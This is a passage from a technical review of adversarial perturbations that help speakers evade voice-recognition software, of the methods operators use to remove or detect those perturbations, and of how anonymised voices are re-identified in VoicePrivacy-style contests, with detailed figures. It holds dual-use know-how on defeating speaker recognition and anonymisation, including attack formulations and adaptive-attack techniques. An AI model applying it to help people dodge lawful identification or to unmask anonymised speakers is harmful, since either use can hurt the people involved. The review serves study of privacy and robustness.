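Stronger cleaning isn't always better. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty in software that detects fake speech, where weak cleaning may leave the perturbation working and strong cleaning may destroy the evidence the software needs. Sound quality matters less to the operator, who can give the cleaned copy to the software and keep the original for people to listen to.

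### Restoring the sound or the identity

In a 2025 study, Chen, Guo and colleagues measured separately whether processing an altered recording restores the original and whether it lets software recognise the speaker again. They trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings by 2,338 people and tested on 20 men and 20 women, using unaltered recordings for enrolment.

They compared two ways of generating perturbations. The momentum method optimises a new perturbation for each recording through repeated gradient steps. A feedforward network, once trained, produces a perturbation in a single pass, which suits live use much better. Their network, SSED, outputs a noise pattern and a mask that sets its strength at each sample.

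The study also varied how much the remover knew. An ignorant remover has only general-purpose cleaning methods. A semi-informed remover has the algorithm that generates the alterations, so it can alter any number of clean recordings and train a denoiser on the pairs. In the well-informed case, the generator and the remover train together, with the generator learning to hide the voice and the remover learning to undo the change.

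They measured the sound with a version of the signal-to-noise ratio that ignores overall loudness. They counted a recording as restored above 50 decibels, where the remaining difference has a hundred-thousandth of the power of the speech. The table gives this measure and the EERs for men; the results for women were similar. The "known" network is ECAPA-TDNN, which they used to generate the perturbations, and the "other" is a network they did not use for this. Unaltered speech had an EER of 1.2% on both networks.

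| Processing | Momentum: match to original (dB) | Momentum: EER, known | Momentum: EER, other | Feedforward: match to original (dB) | Feedforward: EER, known | Feedforward: EER, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 56.7% | 18.0% | 32.4 | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| Added noise | 23.9 | 13.0% | 5.9% | 24.1 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| AAC compression | – | 21.6% | 8.4% | – | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 31.3 | 56.6% | 18.1% | 32.4 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
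| Denoiser trained on altered speech | 35.1 | 30.7% | 5.5% | 40.0 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Remover trained with the generator | – | – | – | 50.3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Adding noise to the momentum recordings lowered their signal-to-noise ratio, measured against the originals, from 31.2 to 23.9 decibels, yet the EER fell from 56.7% to 13.0%. The perturbation had about 0.075% of the power of the speech, and the noise, at 25 decibels, had about 0.32%. Together they make 0.39%, or 24.1 decibels, which is close to the measured 23.9. The whole perturbation was apparently still in the recording but no longer had much effect, so an operator does not need to restore the original sound to identify the speaker.

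The denoiser trained on momentum perturbations came closer to the original sound, but the remaining difference still had about two fifths of the perturbation's power. With a second denoiser design, about 95% remained. On the known network, both denoisers helped the operator less than plain noise did. Results were similar for a second optimised method, the gradient relevance attack. Its perturbations mostly remained in the sound, but the denoiser that worked better for recognition cut the EER from 32.1% to 10.7%.

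Feedforward perturbations were much easier to remove. A denoiser with the same design as the generator left only about a tenth of the difference. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that a network can learn another network's single-pass output more easily than the result of repeated optimisation. Their set-up may also explain part of the result, because the generator had trained alongside a remover and so had learned to produce removable perturbations. When they trained a generator alone and a remover afterwards, nearly half of the difference in sound remained. The EER still fell from 24.0% to 1.5% for men and from 22.1% to 2.3% for women, so the remover recovered the speaker's identity more fully than the original sound.

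The remover trained jointly with the generator restored nearly everything, and transcripts of the restored audio had the same word error rate as those of the original recordings. An evader has no reason to help an operator in this way, but joint training would suit someone who wants a trusted recipient to be able to recover their real voice. The team couldn't test joint training with optimised perturbations, because those methods have no generator network to train.

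General-purpose cleaning was less reliable on unfamiliar speech. On Mandarin recordings of men, adding noise reduced the EER with feedforward perturbations only from 34.3% to 26.3% on the known network. A denoiser trained on English pairs reduced it to 3.2%, so training with knowledge of the algorithm helped even in another language.

Even an incomplete recovery helps the operator. At an EER of 5.9%, the system recognises about 94% of the altered recordings, enough to check most calls against the voice of a PIN's owner. At the same threshold, a search of a million voices would return about 59,000 false matches, compared with 12,000 for unaltered speech at its own threshold. The remaining perturbation therefore protects a speaker better against a large search than against a single comparison.

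Adding noise may also be less effective against evasion than against impersonation. Noise tends to make any two recordings less alike, which lowers an impostor's score, but catching an evader requires raising the score. The EER after adding noise was 3.8% in Bai and colleagues' impersonation test and 13.0% in the evasion test. The two tests used different recordings and noise levels, so this comparison is only suggestive.

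### Opponents who know about each other

Lan and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. They regard resistance to attackers who don't know about it as the minimum that a usable defence must offer. A cleaner that defeats existing perturbations has shown only that those perturbations are fragile. An attacker who knows the cleaner, g, can include it in the calculation:

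minimise S(g(x + δ)), with the same cap on δ

Rounding and compression have no useful gradient, so the attacker applies them to the audio as the defence would, but computes the gradient as if they had changed nothing. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise to find a perturbation that works for most of them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues used these techniques to defeat most of the 22 cleaning methods they tested. Compression at a constant bitrate held up better, because it changes the audio too much for the attacker to treat it as unchanged. The informed attacker could still succeed against constant-bitrate AAC and MP3, but one type of attack needed perturbations roughly 70 to 100 times as powerful as without compression.

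Bai and colleagues gave their impersonators full knowledge of the cleaner. The table shows the EERs on ECAPA-TDNN for 50-step momentum attacks.

| Cleaning | Ordinary speech | Attacker unaware of the cleaner | Attacker who knows the cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Plain added noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Diffusion model | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
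| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise worked as well as any other cleaner against an unaware attacker but failed badly against an informed one. An operator who tested only against unaware attackers would have chosen plain noise as the simplest option without discovering this weakness.

The same rule applies to evasion methods. On a live call, the evader has to choose the alteration first, usually without knowing which cleaner the operator will use. The operator can then try several on the recording. If the evader used published software, the operator can also run it on clean speech and train a remover on the results. Fast methods for live calls, such as VoiceBlock and V-Cloak, use feedforward networks, and trained removers worked best against alterations made by this type of network. VoiceBlock may be harder to undo because it filters the voice instead of adding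 a perturbation. An evasion method's success on uncleaned audio is therefore the best result the evader can expect.

### Detecting altered audio

Cleaning can also expose an alteration. The software scores a recording against a stored voice, cleans the recording, scores it again and compares the two scores. The score might go from 0.61 to 0.58 for an ordinary recording and from 0.10 to 0.45 for an altered one. The operator uses ordinary recordings to choose how large a change should raise an alarm.

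Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDD*, built a detector that hides a tenth of the mel spectrogram, adds noise, and has a diffusion model rebuild the full spectrogram with help from a transcript. It caught 96.9% of altered recordings while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Replacing the original audio with the cleaned version raised the EER on ordinary speech from 1.4% to 4.0%, but an operator can avoid this by using the cleaned version only to detect altered recordings. The group's 2026 method caught 96.6% with 1% false alarms.

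If prisoners altered one in every thousand of 20 million calls, a detector with the 2026 figures would catch about 19,300 altered calls but also flag about 199,800 ordinary ones, so 91% of its flags would still be wrong. The attackers in these tests were also trying to impersonate someone, and they did not take the detector into account.

Comparing a caller's scores before and after cleaning can reveal evasion only if the software uses the caller's own stored voice. If a prisoner uses a cellmate's PIN and alters his own voice, his score against the cellmate is low before cleaning and probably low afterwards, so nothing looks unusual. The software would first have to search the stored voices for his.

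### Retraining the recogniser

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own network while training it and teach it to give the right answer on the altered recordings. Formally, they look for network values θ that

minimise the average, over all training recordings, of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L measures the network's error, y is the correct answer and the maximum covers every perturbation within the cap. Each training step then requires an attack, which makes training much slower.

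Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network in this way to name 251 speakers. Ten-step attacks cut the ordinary version's accuracy to zero and the retrained version's to 58.2%. Retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings from 99.06% to 95.67%, which more than quadrupled the errors. It did nothing against Kenansville, which left both versions with 0.03% accuracy. Adding Kenansville examples to the training didn't help much either.

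The best result came from combining retraining with a random step that groups similar frames of speech and replaces each group with its average. This version scored 97.81% on ordinary speech and 93.65% under the ten-step attack, even though the attacker knew about the defence. The network could identify only the people in its training data, so the result may not apply to systems that enrol new speakers.

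Retraining also works on speech recognition. Nafez and colleagues used it to defend privately adapted copies of public models against an attack they had devised. Standard adversarial training, which tries to protect the private copy against every possible perturbation, still left poor transcripts under attack. They therefore trained the copy on perturbations computed against the public version, since those are the ones an outsider can make. They also penalised the copy when its internal representation of altered speech moved away from the public model's representation of the clean recording.

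The full method cut the average word error rate (WER) under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, still well above the undefended copies' 16.4% on ordinary speech. If the WER approximates the chance of missing a keyword, a search for a word that the caller says three times would succeed 98% of the time instead of 21%. Nafez and colleagues report that cleaning the audio often failed against these perturbations and could make ordinary transcripts worse. Neural codecs nearly undid the perturbations in Prescott and colleagues' test, but those were probably fainter.

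An informed attacker can retrain the public model with the same method and attack the result. Perturbations made this way still transferred well to the first version of the defence. A later version added training on perturbations computed from the public and private models together. This helped substantially against informed attackers but somewhat reduced protection against simpler ones, so the operator has to decide which kind is more likely.

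### Protective noise against voice cloning

People who add noise to their recordings to prevent voice cloning face a problem similar to the evader's, since a cloner can clean the audio first. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three such protections against six cloning systems, using recordings of 25 people. With the protection in place, two speaker-verification networks accepted 4% to 16% of the clones on average, depending on the protection.

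An existing diffusion cleaner raised the acceptance rates to 60% and 65%. Fan and colleagues noticed that it also damaged details of the voice that cloning software needs, so they added a second model to repair them. They guided this model with the average spectrogram of each speech sound, reasoning that protective noise changes the voice but leaves the words mostly intact. This raised acceptance to 71% and 82%. In a listening test, 20 people also judged these clones closer to the real speaker.

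Fan and colleagues trained their repair model without any protected recordings. They paired unprotected recordings with cleaned versions of the same recordings, because protected and unprotected speech look much alike after the first cleaning. A cloner who knows nothing about the protection can therefore remove much of its effect. An operator who only wants to recognise the speaker needs less detail than a cloner, but noise designed to hide a speaker may not behave like noise designed to stop cloning.

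They also let the protector take the cleaner into account. Even when the protector averaged over 15 random runs of the cleaner, one of the verification networks accepted more than 80% of the clones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cleaner's many steps made exact gradients impractical and the protector had to approximate them. The test also covered only one protection and one cloning system, so a better attack on the cleaner may exist. But a speaker has to publish the recording before the cloner chooses a cleaner, and can't strengthen the protection on copies that others have already saved.

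## Evasion compared with replacing the voice

A speaker can also hide by replacing their voice. Voice anonymisation software reproduces the words of a recording in another voice, which may imitate a real person's or be invented. People who know the speaker then don't recognise the voice, whereas an adversarial perturbation misleads only the software and leaves the voice recognisable to them.

Which method is more useful depends on who is listening. A whistleblower giving a radio interview has to hide from former colleagues as well as software, and colleagues can still recognise a perturbed voice. A prisoner phoning his mother wants her to recognise his voice, so replacing it would not suit him. Engineers design anonymisers to preserve the words, so a keyword search works nearly as well on anonymised speech as on ordinary speech.

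### Changing the voice for machines only

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), who run a series of voice anonymisation contests, call fully replacing a voice "synchronous" anonymisation because it changes the apparent speaker for both people and machines. "Asynchronous" anonymisation changes the apparent speaker only for machines.

Asynchronous methods are evasion attacks that must also prevent a speaker's recordings from being linked to each other. A perturbation that only pushes recordings away from the speaker's real voice tends to push them all to roughly the same place. If someone makes forty calls this way, the operator can't name the caller but can tell that one person made them all. If the caller gives their name in one call, the operator can identify them in the other thirty-nine.

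Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, trained a network to avoid this. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

−0.5 × cos(s′, s) + 0.15 × cos(e′, e) − 0.35 × cos(e′, m)

Here s and s′ are the sound features before and after the change, and e and e′ are the speaker embeddings. The network processes recordings of many people together, and m is the average embedding of the altered recordings. The first term keeps the sound similar, the second moves the embedding away from that of the real voice, and the third gathers the embeddings of everyone's altered recordings around one point. Some earlier methods gathered them around a real person's voice, so a recognition system would have matched the recordings to that person.

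The table gives equal error rates (EER) on five recognisers. The network trained against ECAPA-TDNN only.

| Recogniser | Unaltered speech | Altered speech against the real voice | Altered speech against altered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.5% | 46.8% | 38.9% |
| xi-vector | 2.1% | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| CAM++ | 6.2% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| ResNet34 | 1.8% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| ResNet100 | 0.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

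Without the third term, the speaker was harder to identify but easier to track from call to call. The EER against the real voice on ECAPA-TDNN rose to 71.5%, while the EER between altered recordings fell to 21.8%.

The method transferred best to the xi-vector system, whose encoder has the same structure as ECAPA-TDNN's. It did little against ResNet100, the strongest recogniser on unaltered speech, which would still recognise about 93% of the altered recordings. Cleaning the recordings also weakened the method. Coarsely rounding the samples cut the EER on ECAPA-TDNN from 46.8% to 7.6%, and AAC compression cut it to 18.0%.

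The altered recordings still sounded like the same people. Fifteen listeners rated how alike the speakers in two recordings sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Altered recordings scored 4.28 against their originals, and originals scored 4.30 against themselves. The test used only ten speakers, but the gap of 0.02 suggests that listeners noticed little or no change in the voices.

### Taking speech apart and rebuilding it

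Synchronous anonymisers usually separate what a person says from how they sound, then combine the words with another voice. The contest organisers published six systems, B1 to B6, for entrants to build on.

B2 is the simplest and uses no neural network. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, called resonances, which differ between people. B2 expresses each resonance as an angle φ between 0 and π, where π stands for 8,000 hertz, and changes the angle to φ^α. It picks a new random α between 0.5 and 0.9 for each recording. If α is 0.8, a resonance at 1,273 hertz moves up to about 1,460, and one at 5,093 hertz moves down to about 4,430.

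B3 converts the recording into a sequence of speech sounds and measures the pitch, loudness and length of each. It generates a speaker embedding at least a set distance from the original, multiplies each sound's pitch and loudness by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, leaves the lengths unchanged, and synthesises the result. A sound at 120 hertz could come out anywhere from 72 to 168 hertz.

B5 uses a network to turn speech into a series of feature vectors, then rounds each one to the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. If the features were single numbers and the codebook contained only 0 and 1, one person's 0.2 and another's 0.4 would both become 0, removing that difference between their voices. A synthesiser then produces the speech in one of 247 voices, following the original pitch. B4 also reduces the content to entries from a fixed list, but a language model then generates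 the new speech from those entries and a sample of another person's voice.

The most drastic approach transcribes the recording and has text-to-speech software read the transcript aloud, so only the words of the original carry over.

### An operator with the same software

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, which began in 2020, scores anonymisers against an operator who has the same software. The operator has several ordinary recordings of each person they are looking for and runs them through the anonymiser, so that both sides of the comparison have had the same processing. They also anonymise 360 hours of audiobook speech by 921 readers and train an ECAPA-TDNN network to tell those readers apart. If the anonymiser leaves a trace of the original voice, the network can learn to find it. The operator lacks only the random choices the software made for each recording, such as the replacement voice.

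Papers call this a semi-informed attacker. The first contest also tested weaker attackers. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that many anonymisers had EERs above 50% against an operator who didn't know about the anonymisation. The best results were 33% to 43% when the operator anonymised the reference recordings, and 16% to 26% when they also retrained the recogniser. Most tests of evasion in a live call correspond to the case where the operator doesn't know, which is the easiest for the speaker. According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), the 2026 contest still uses an attacker who retrains the recogniser.

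Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems to the third contest, in 2024. The organisers tested them on 1,496 recordings of 20 men and 20 women. They also measured the word error rate (WER) and how often software identified the correct emotion from four options, where guessing would score 25%. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Method | EER | WER | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
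| None | Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| B2 | Moves the resonances | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| T8-2 | Swaps each frame for similar frames of another speaker | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| B3 | Speech sounds and an invented voice | 27.3% | 4.4% | 37.6% |
| B4 | Language model and a voice sample | 30.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| B5 | Codebook | 34.3% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec that separates voice from content | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
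| T8-5 | Random choice between T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |
| T8-1 | Transcript read out by text-to-speech | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

B2 made transcripts five times worse and gave no protection against a recogniser trained on similar output, which recognised speakers as well as with ordinary speech. A listener might still take B2's output for a different person. A simple voice changer probably has the same weakness if the operator knows which one the caller is using.

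T8-1 came close to perfect anonymity but removed nearly all the emotion. That would spoil a call to a relative, though it would also defeat software that detects distress. T8-5 was a compromise that sent about 60% of recordings through T8-1 and 40% through T8-2, which had an EER of only 6.9% on its own. T8-5's average EER of 41.3% may hide how poorly some recordings were protected. The chance that none of a speaker's five recordings goes through T8-2 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and an operator who could tell which recordings did might need only those to identify the speaker.

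Six submitted systems reached an EER of 40%, but two of them broke the contest's rules. One was T10-2, which had the best balance between protecting privacy and preserving words and emotion. Its team didn't randomise the training data in the same way as the test recordings, and Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the opponent and inflated the EER.

The averages also hide differences between men and women. One system had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, and another had 24% for women and 37% for men. All the speech in the privacy test was clean English from audiobooks, so the results don't show how well anonymisers work with phone lines, noise or overlapping speech.

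### Stronger opponents

In a follow-up contest, entrants attacked the anonymisers instead of building them. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) points out that the earlier contests had often fixed the operator's method in advance, whereas a real operator can use any clue they find. The organisers chose B3, B4, B5 and four entries with EERs above 40%, including T8-5 and T10-2, as targets.

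*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams submitted recognisers, and that the best one for each anonymiser cut the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%, compared with a baseline attacker trained on speech from 921 readers. The team that did best against six of the seven anonymisers took a ResNet already trained to recognise speakers and fine-tuned it on the anonymised speech. The ranking of the anonymisers also changed, so the winner of the 2024 contest might have been the wrong choice.

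The organisers give inconsistent figures for how much protection remained. Their 2025 summary puts the best anonymisers above 25%. Their 2026 paper puts all seven at 20% or more in one passage, but its conclusion puts the four strongest below 20%. All four started above 40%, so the figure in the conclusion can't be right if the largest cut was 18 points.

The EERs have since fallen further. The 2026 contest's standard opponent uses WavLM, a network pretrained on a large amount of speech, to extract features for the recogniser. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* reports that this opponent reduced the EER of B4 from 30.3% to 14.3% and that of B5 from 34.3% to 21.3%, with no change to the anonymisers. At an EER of 14.3%, an operator who compares one recording with one suspect recognises about 86% of genuine matches.

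Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) examine this problem, which researchers call privacy overestimation, in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*. An EER depends both on how well the anonymiser removes traces of the speaker and on how well the recogniser finds what is left. A broken recogniser that gave random scores would have an EER of 50% even on untouched recordings. Developers of anonymisers usually have to build the recogniser they test against, and may not notice that it is poor. A high EER therefore shows only that this recogniser failed, although a low one does prove that the protection is weak.

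Similarity rank disclosure, a proposed alternative to the EER, measures in bits how much a comparison reveals about the speaker. If 1,024 people are equally likely to be the speaker, the operator needs 10 bits of information to identify the right one. A comparison that narrows them down to 128 equally likely people discloses 3 bits. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applies the measure to pitch and the mix of speech sounds as well as speaker embeddings. The measure can therefore reveal a leak that a particular recogniser ignores, but only in the features tested.

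### What the new voice leaves behind

Anonymisers mostly replace timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation*, compared a network that relies mainly on timbre with one trained to use other cues, such as rhythm, accent and speaking style. They anonymised the reference recordings but didn't retrain either network on anonymised speech. These are the EERs.

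| Anonymiser | Network that uses timbre | Network that uses other cues |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| B5 | 48.7% | 42.0% |
| T8-5 | 48.2% | 36.3% |
| T10-2 | 35.9% | 22.1% |

B4 looks perfect against the first network. T10-2 scores 22.1%, lower than its 40.4% in the contest, even though the opponent there had the advantage of retraining. This supports the organisers' suspicion that T10-2's contest score was too high.

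Accent is one of the surviving cues. Bakari and colleagues ran a classifier on recordings of 130 people with 13 English accents. It was right for 57% of the original recordings, 28% after B4 and 8% after B5, which is what guessing among 13 accents would give. After B5, the classifier still recognised 56% of Canadians but none of the Scottish, Irish or South Asian speakers. This is probably because B5 makes most people sound North American, so the Canadians' score isn't evidence that their own accent survived. After B4, it still recognised 41% of Scottish and 62% of English speakers, which may be enough to identify a Scot in a small group of suspects.

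A modified B4, with a new final stage that also uses the spelling of the words, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 18%. Bakari and colleagues changed two things at once, so they can't tell which change helped.

Speech timing can also identify people. B3 copies the length of every speech sound into its output, so a speaker who draws out their vowels still does so in the new voice. Tomashenko and colleagues cite several studies in which such durations revealed speakers' identities after anonymisation.

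Changing the sound of a recording does not change the speaker's choice of words. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) found that audio and linguistic content together identified speakers better than either alone, and that word choice became more informative as the number of recordings grew. In ordinary conversation speakers choose their own words, but an audiobook's words are its author's, so tests on audiobooks may partly measure whether two passages come from similar books.

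Replacing a speaker's voice protects them much less when more of their speech is available. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tested B3 and B5 on 4,949 people with three kinds of recogniser, all retrained on anonymised speech. They counted a person as linked when an anonymised sample matched that person's reference recordings better than anyone else's, in comparison groups of 21 to 22,024 people. Most people were almost never linked from one recording, but most were linked in all 55 trials when five were used. The recordings averaged about five seconds, so about 25 seconds of speech was enough to link most people, even though the software had used a different replacement voice for each recording.

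Few people were consistently easy or hard to link across the 18 combinations of anonymiser, recogniser and amount of speech. Only 5 people were always among the easiest to link and 166 were always among the hardest, while about 87% were among the easiest at least once. A speaker therefore can't assume that a result against one recogniser holds for another.

A caller would have to keep one replacement voice throughout a phone call, because a new voice for every sentence would bewilder the other person. Dufour and colleagues avoided fixed voices because an operator may learn to recognise the replacement. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* leaves that case to future work. If each caller had their own fixed voice, it would also link all their calls.

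An operator may not need to compare voices to identify a speaker. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) used software to infer gender, age group, accent and profession from the speech of 72 celebrities. Based on their true attributes rather than the inferred ones, 39% of the celebrities had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. This is unsurprising in such a small group, because the categories allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 combinations. A far smaller share of people would be unique in a city.

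Rahman and colleagues report that the software named the right person 18% to 29% of the time, against 1.4% for guessing, when it inferred the attributes from one anonymised recording and compared them with profiles from ordinary speech. These figures may be too high, because the results of a related test with B3 are inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues report a 38% success rate against the celebrities' true profiles, which requires all four attributes to be right, but the software got the profession right only 26% of the time. They may have counted only the speakers whose inferred profile matched somebody's.

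### Altering the reference recordings in advance

The operator's strongest method needs reference recordings that pass through the anonymiser properly. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* describes a perturbation, applied in advance, that is meant to spoil these recordings, and tests it on B4 and B5.

The perturbation targets the codebook. In the example with only two entries, a feature of 0.4 becomes 0, but if the perturbation raises it to 0.6 it becomes 1, and the anonymiser reproduces the wrong sound. The researchers wanted as many of these flips as possible. Counting flips gives no useful gradient, so they used a substitute:

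maximise (1/T) × Σ |hₜ′ − hₜ|, summed over all T frames

Here hₜ is the feature vector for frame t before the rounding step, and hₜ′ is the same vector after the change to the audio. The method repeated gradient steps until 95% of the frames had flipped, up to a limit of 700 steps. When most frames had flipped, the anonymised reference recording was largely unintelligible, so a recogniser could learn little from it. The speaker doesn't need to know which recogniser the operator uses, only which anonymiser, and the speaker chose that.

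The table gives the EERs against the 2026 opponent and the WER of the reference recordings after the change but before anonymisation. The cap appears to limit the total size of the perturbation over the recording, not the change to each sample.

| Cap on the perturbation | EER, B4 | WER, B4 | EER, B5 | WER, B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 14.3% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 2.1% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
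| 0.1 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 7.0% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| None | 45.1% | 29.6% | 46.6% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline result, a rise in EER from 14% to 45%, comes from the B4 test without a cap. In that test, the standard transcription software got almost 30% of the words wrong. A second recogniser had a WER of 6.6% on the same recordings, so much of the damage may be specific to one program. A cap of 0.3 gives nearly the same EER with far fewer transcription errors, which matters to people who post videos with captions. Audio quality is also better with the cap. B4 had a PESQ score of 3.51 with it and 2.55 without it, out of about 4.5, but the researchers did only informal listening tests.

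They also tested, with B4 and the 2026 opponent, whether the operator could clean the reference recordings before anonymising them. Faint added noise and a general-purpose diffusion cleaner each brought the EER down to between 20% and 22% at every cap, but not back to 14.3%, because both slightly damaged the speech. Stronger noise harmed the operator's recordings more than the perturbation had. A third cleaner, a diffusion model trained on speech that contained adversarial perturbations, removed almost all of the protection at caps up to 0.3. The researchers argue that the method still deters operators by making them spend more on computing, but this is a small obstacle to a police force with one important suspect.

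An operator might also compare unaltered reference recordings directly with the anonymised speech. Bakari and colleagues did this for B4, and their network for rhythm, accent and style had an EER of 34.2%. The perturbation is designed to affect the anonymiser, so it may do little to stop such a comparison, although nobody has tested the two together.

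## Whether evasion protects privacy

A speaker who alters their audio to stay private relies on five claims:

1. Recognition software depends on parts of the sound that listeners don't need.
2. The speaker can alter the audio that the operator will hold.
3. The alteration works on a system that the speaker knows nothing about.
4. It goes on working after the operator updates the system.
5. Partial protection is better than none.

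### Inaudible detail and control of the recording

Experiments such as Park and Kim's support the claim that these networks rely on sound that listeners don't need. Engineers may eventually train this weakness away, but they have known about it since at least 2014, and retraining has only reduced it. However, an operator only needs a network that this particular alteration doesn't fool, even if the network has other weaknesses. Such a network could rely more on accent and rhythm, which a perturbation mostly preserves because the voice has to sound the same to friends.

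Control over the audio is harder to get. Speakers can alter only audio that passes through their own equipment, which excludes calls on a prison's wall telephone, meetings recorded by a colleague's meeting assistant and every call they made before they heard of evasion. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is looking for an AI system that would recognise detainees and the people they phone. Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that the agency wants to build voice profiles from millions of calls already in its archives. ICE has only asked companies for information so far, but if it buys such a system, it could profile relatives from calls they answered years ago, and they cannot alter those recordings.

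A person evading recognition needs to control only one of the two samples being compared. In *SoK*, Wenger, Shan and colleagues surveyed thirty tools that people can use against face recognition. Some tools corrupt the photos from which an operator builds a system, and these can fail if clean photos are already online. Others alter the new photo that the operator is trying to identify, and these can work even if the operator has perfect reference photos. Altering a call is like altering the new photo, so it can work even if a jail took the caller's voiceprint at booking.

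### Systems the speaker can't test

A speaker usually has to prepare the alteration on one system and use it against another, where it may not work. VoiceBlock, for example, worked far better on the network used in its training than on an unfamiliar one. Attacks on speech recognition also transfer poorly. Liao and colleagues used Whisper small to compute several earlier types of attack, and most had little effect on two recognisers of a different design, especially if the operator had cleaned the audio or retrained the recogniser.

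Research on face recognition gives a further reason for doubt, because the usual tests may overstate how well evasion tools work. A working face-recognition system finds the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined thirteen published methods and found that most tests since 2022 had only shrunk the whole photo or cropped a box around the face. When they put the same altered photos through the steps of a working system, the protection given by a standard momentum attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that given by their own attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three modern recognisers that neither attack had used, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its protection and theirs lost 20% to 69%.

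Voice researchers can make the same mistake by testing on clean files instead of phone calls. The face study suggests a remedy similar to including a phone codec when computing a voice perturbation. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in their computation, protection against unfamiliar recognisers and a commercial service rose by 24 to 58 percentage points.

Protection can also vary between recognisers. *LowKey*, a 2021 tool, alters people's photos before they post them. *AuraMask* (2026) reports that two recognisers still matched 97% of the photos LowKey altered, while a third matched 47%. The test compared each photo with its own altered copy, which is the easiest kind of match, so LowKey may do better in practice. Still, users wouldn't know which of the three recognisers they faced. Wenger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 30 tools had been tested on any real-world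 system.

### Recordings outlast the alteration

The claim that an alteration keeps working is the weakest of the five, because an operator can store a call and process it again with later software, and the speaker can't alter the stored copy.

In 1980 FBI agents recorded a man arranging a secret meeting with the Soviet embassy in Washington, but couldn't identify him. Only in 1985, with a Russian defector's help, did the FBI identify him as Ronald Pelton, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. By January 2006, according to a classified memo described by The Intercept (2018), NSA analysts had used speaker recognition to match old recordings of Pelton to one another. He was presumably speaking in his ordinary voice, so the case shows only that new software can make old recordings useful.

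Some callers in Yemen disguised their voices, and this seems to have worked for a while. In 2007 NSA analysts noticed that the voices of two suspected al-Qaeda associates were outside the normal human frequency range, and they found others over the next few years. Some callers had shifted their pitch so far that they sounded like cartoon chipmunks. Analysts speculated that disguised voices had helped people behind the attempted airliner bombing of December 2009 escape recognition. By 2010 the NSA had software that searched recordings for altered voices. The software found at least 80 in Yemen among more than a million pieces of audio, which reportedly led agents to persons of interest on several new phone numbers.

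An adversarial perturbation is much subtler than a chipmunk voice, but it has to survive every later update. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each year's new software, independently of the other years, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten years (0.9¹⁰). A large archive makes things worse. Suppose that a new model recognises just 3% of a caller's altered recordings, and the operator has 200 of them. If the recordings succeed or fail independently, the chance that the model recognises at least one is

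1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ = 99.8%

One match isn't proof, but it gives an investigator a name to check against the other 199 calls.

The most careful tests of this problem concern photos. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied LowKey and Fawkes, a similar tool with more than 500,000 downloads. Both alter the photos a person posts, so that a system built from those photos won't recognise the person in a new, unaltered one. The tools raised an ordinary network's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%, but the system's operator could still defeat them in two ways.

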